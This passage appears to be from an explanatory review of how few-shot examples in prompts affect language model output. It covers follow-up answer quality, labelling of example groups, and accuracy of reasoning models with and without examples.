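Zhao and colleagues' table shows a clear loss with one example but no steady decline after that, although they conclude that more examples lead to larger declines. The last row also contains an error, because 7.58 and 6.48 average 7.03, not 7.21. If two digits were swapped and the follow-up score was really 6.84, the published average would be correct. In that case, adding a second and third example made no difference to the follow-up score.

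Tests with up to 50 examples give some further support for a small decline, but all these results come from a single model with 7 billion weights. MT-Bench also measures the general quality of answers rather than adherence to a requested style. An example that makes an answer more deadpan might lower its score while giving the user what they asked for. Adding examples may therefore reduce general quality, but these results don't show that examples fail to change the style.

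The largest loss came when the prompt contained example questions without answers, and the instruction-tuned model's score fell from 7.92 to 4.29. Zhao and colleagues read the responses and found the cause: the model sometimes answered the example questions as well as the real one. This is a reasonable reading of the prompt, since nothing marked the earlier questions as already dealt with. They report this failure only for examples without answers, but it shows why a prompt should make clear where the examples end and the request begins.

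### Examples that fit only the first answer

Most examples show a single request and a single response, which can make later answers in a conversation worse. Zhao and colleagues tested base models with increasing numbers of such examples in the prompt. The models' first answers improved until the prompt had about 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off. Their answers to the follow-up question got worse and eventually scored lower than with no examples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models imitated the one-question pattern and failed to adapt to a longer conversation.

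Examples with a follow-up question reduced the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, extending the three URIAL examples by one turn raised the follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44 and the first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.31. For Mistral 7B, the follow-up score rose only from 5.55 to 5.68. Fine-tuning worked better because it improved follow-up answers even when the training examples had only one turn.

Clear labels helped in some cases. When the researchers combined URIAL with three longer examples, adding a line to introduce each group raised Mistral's follow-up score from 5.88 to 6.31 but lowered its first-answer score from 7.46 to 7.20. With six longer examples, the labels brought no consistent benefit.

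### Examples for models that reason first

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, so an example of how to solve it may be unnecessary or may interfere. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in altered versions of the real world. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without examples, but its accuracy fell to between 88% and 98% with them, depending on which rules of the world had changed.

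Models without reasoning training often lost more accuracy than reasoning models did. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, though Qwen 2.5 72B stayed at 97% or above. These results measure whether answers were correct, not whether they followed a requested style.

On other tasks, removing the examples sharply reduces accuracy. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) reports one problem-solving task on which GPT-4o's accuracy was 89.1% with examples and 5.5% without them. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 83.6% to 10.9%. These drops suggest that the examples supplied something essential that the instructions left out. Removing the examples generally hurt reasoning models less, perhaps because they could infer more of the missing information.
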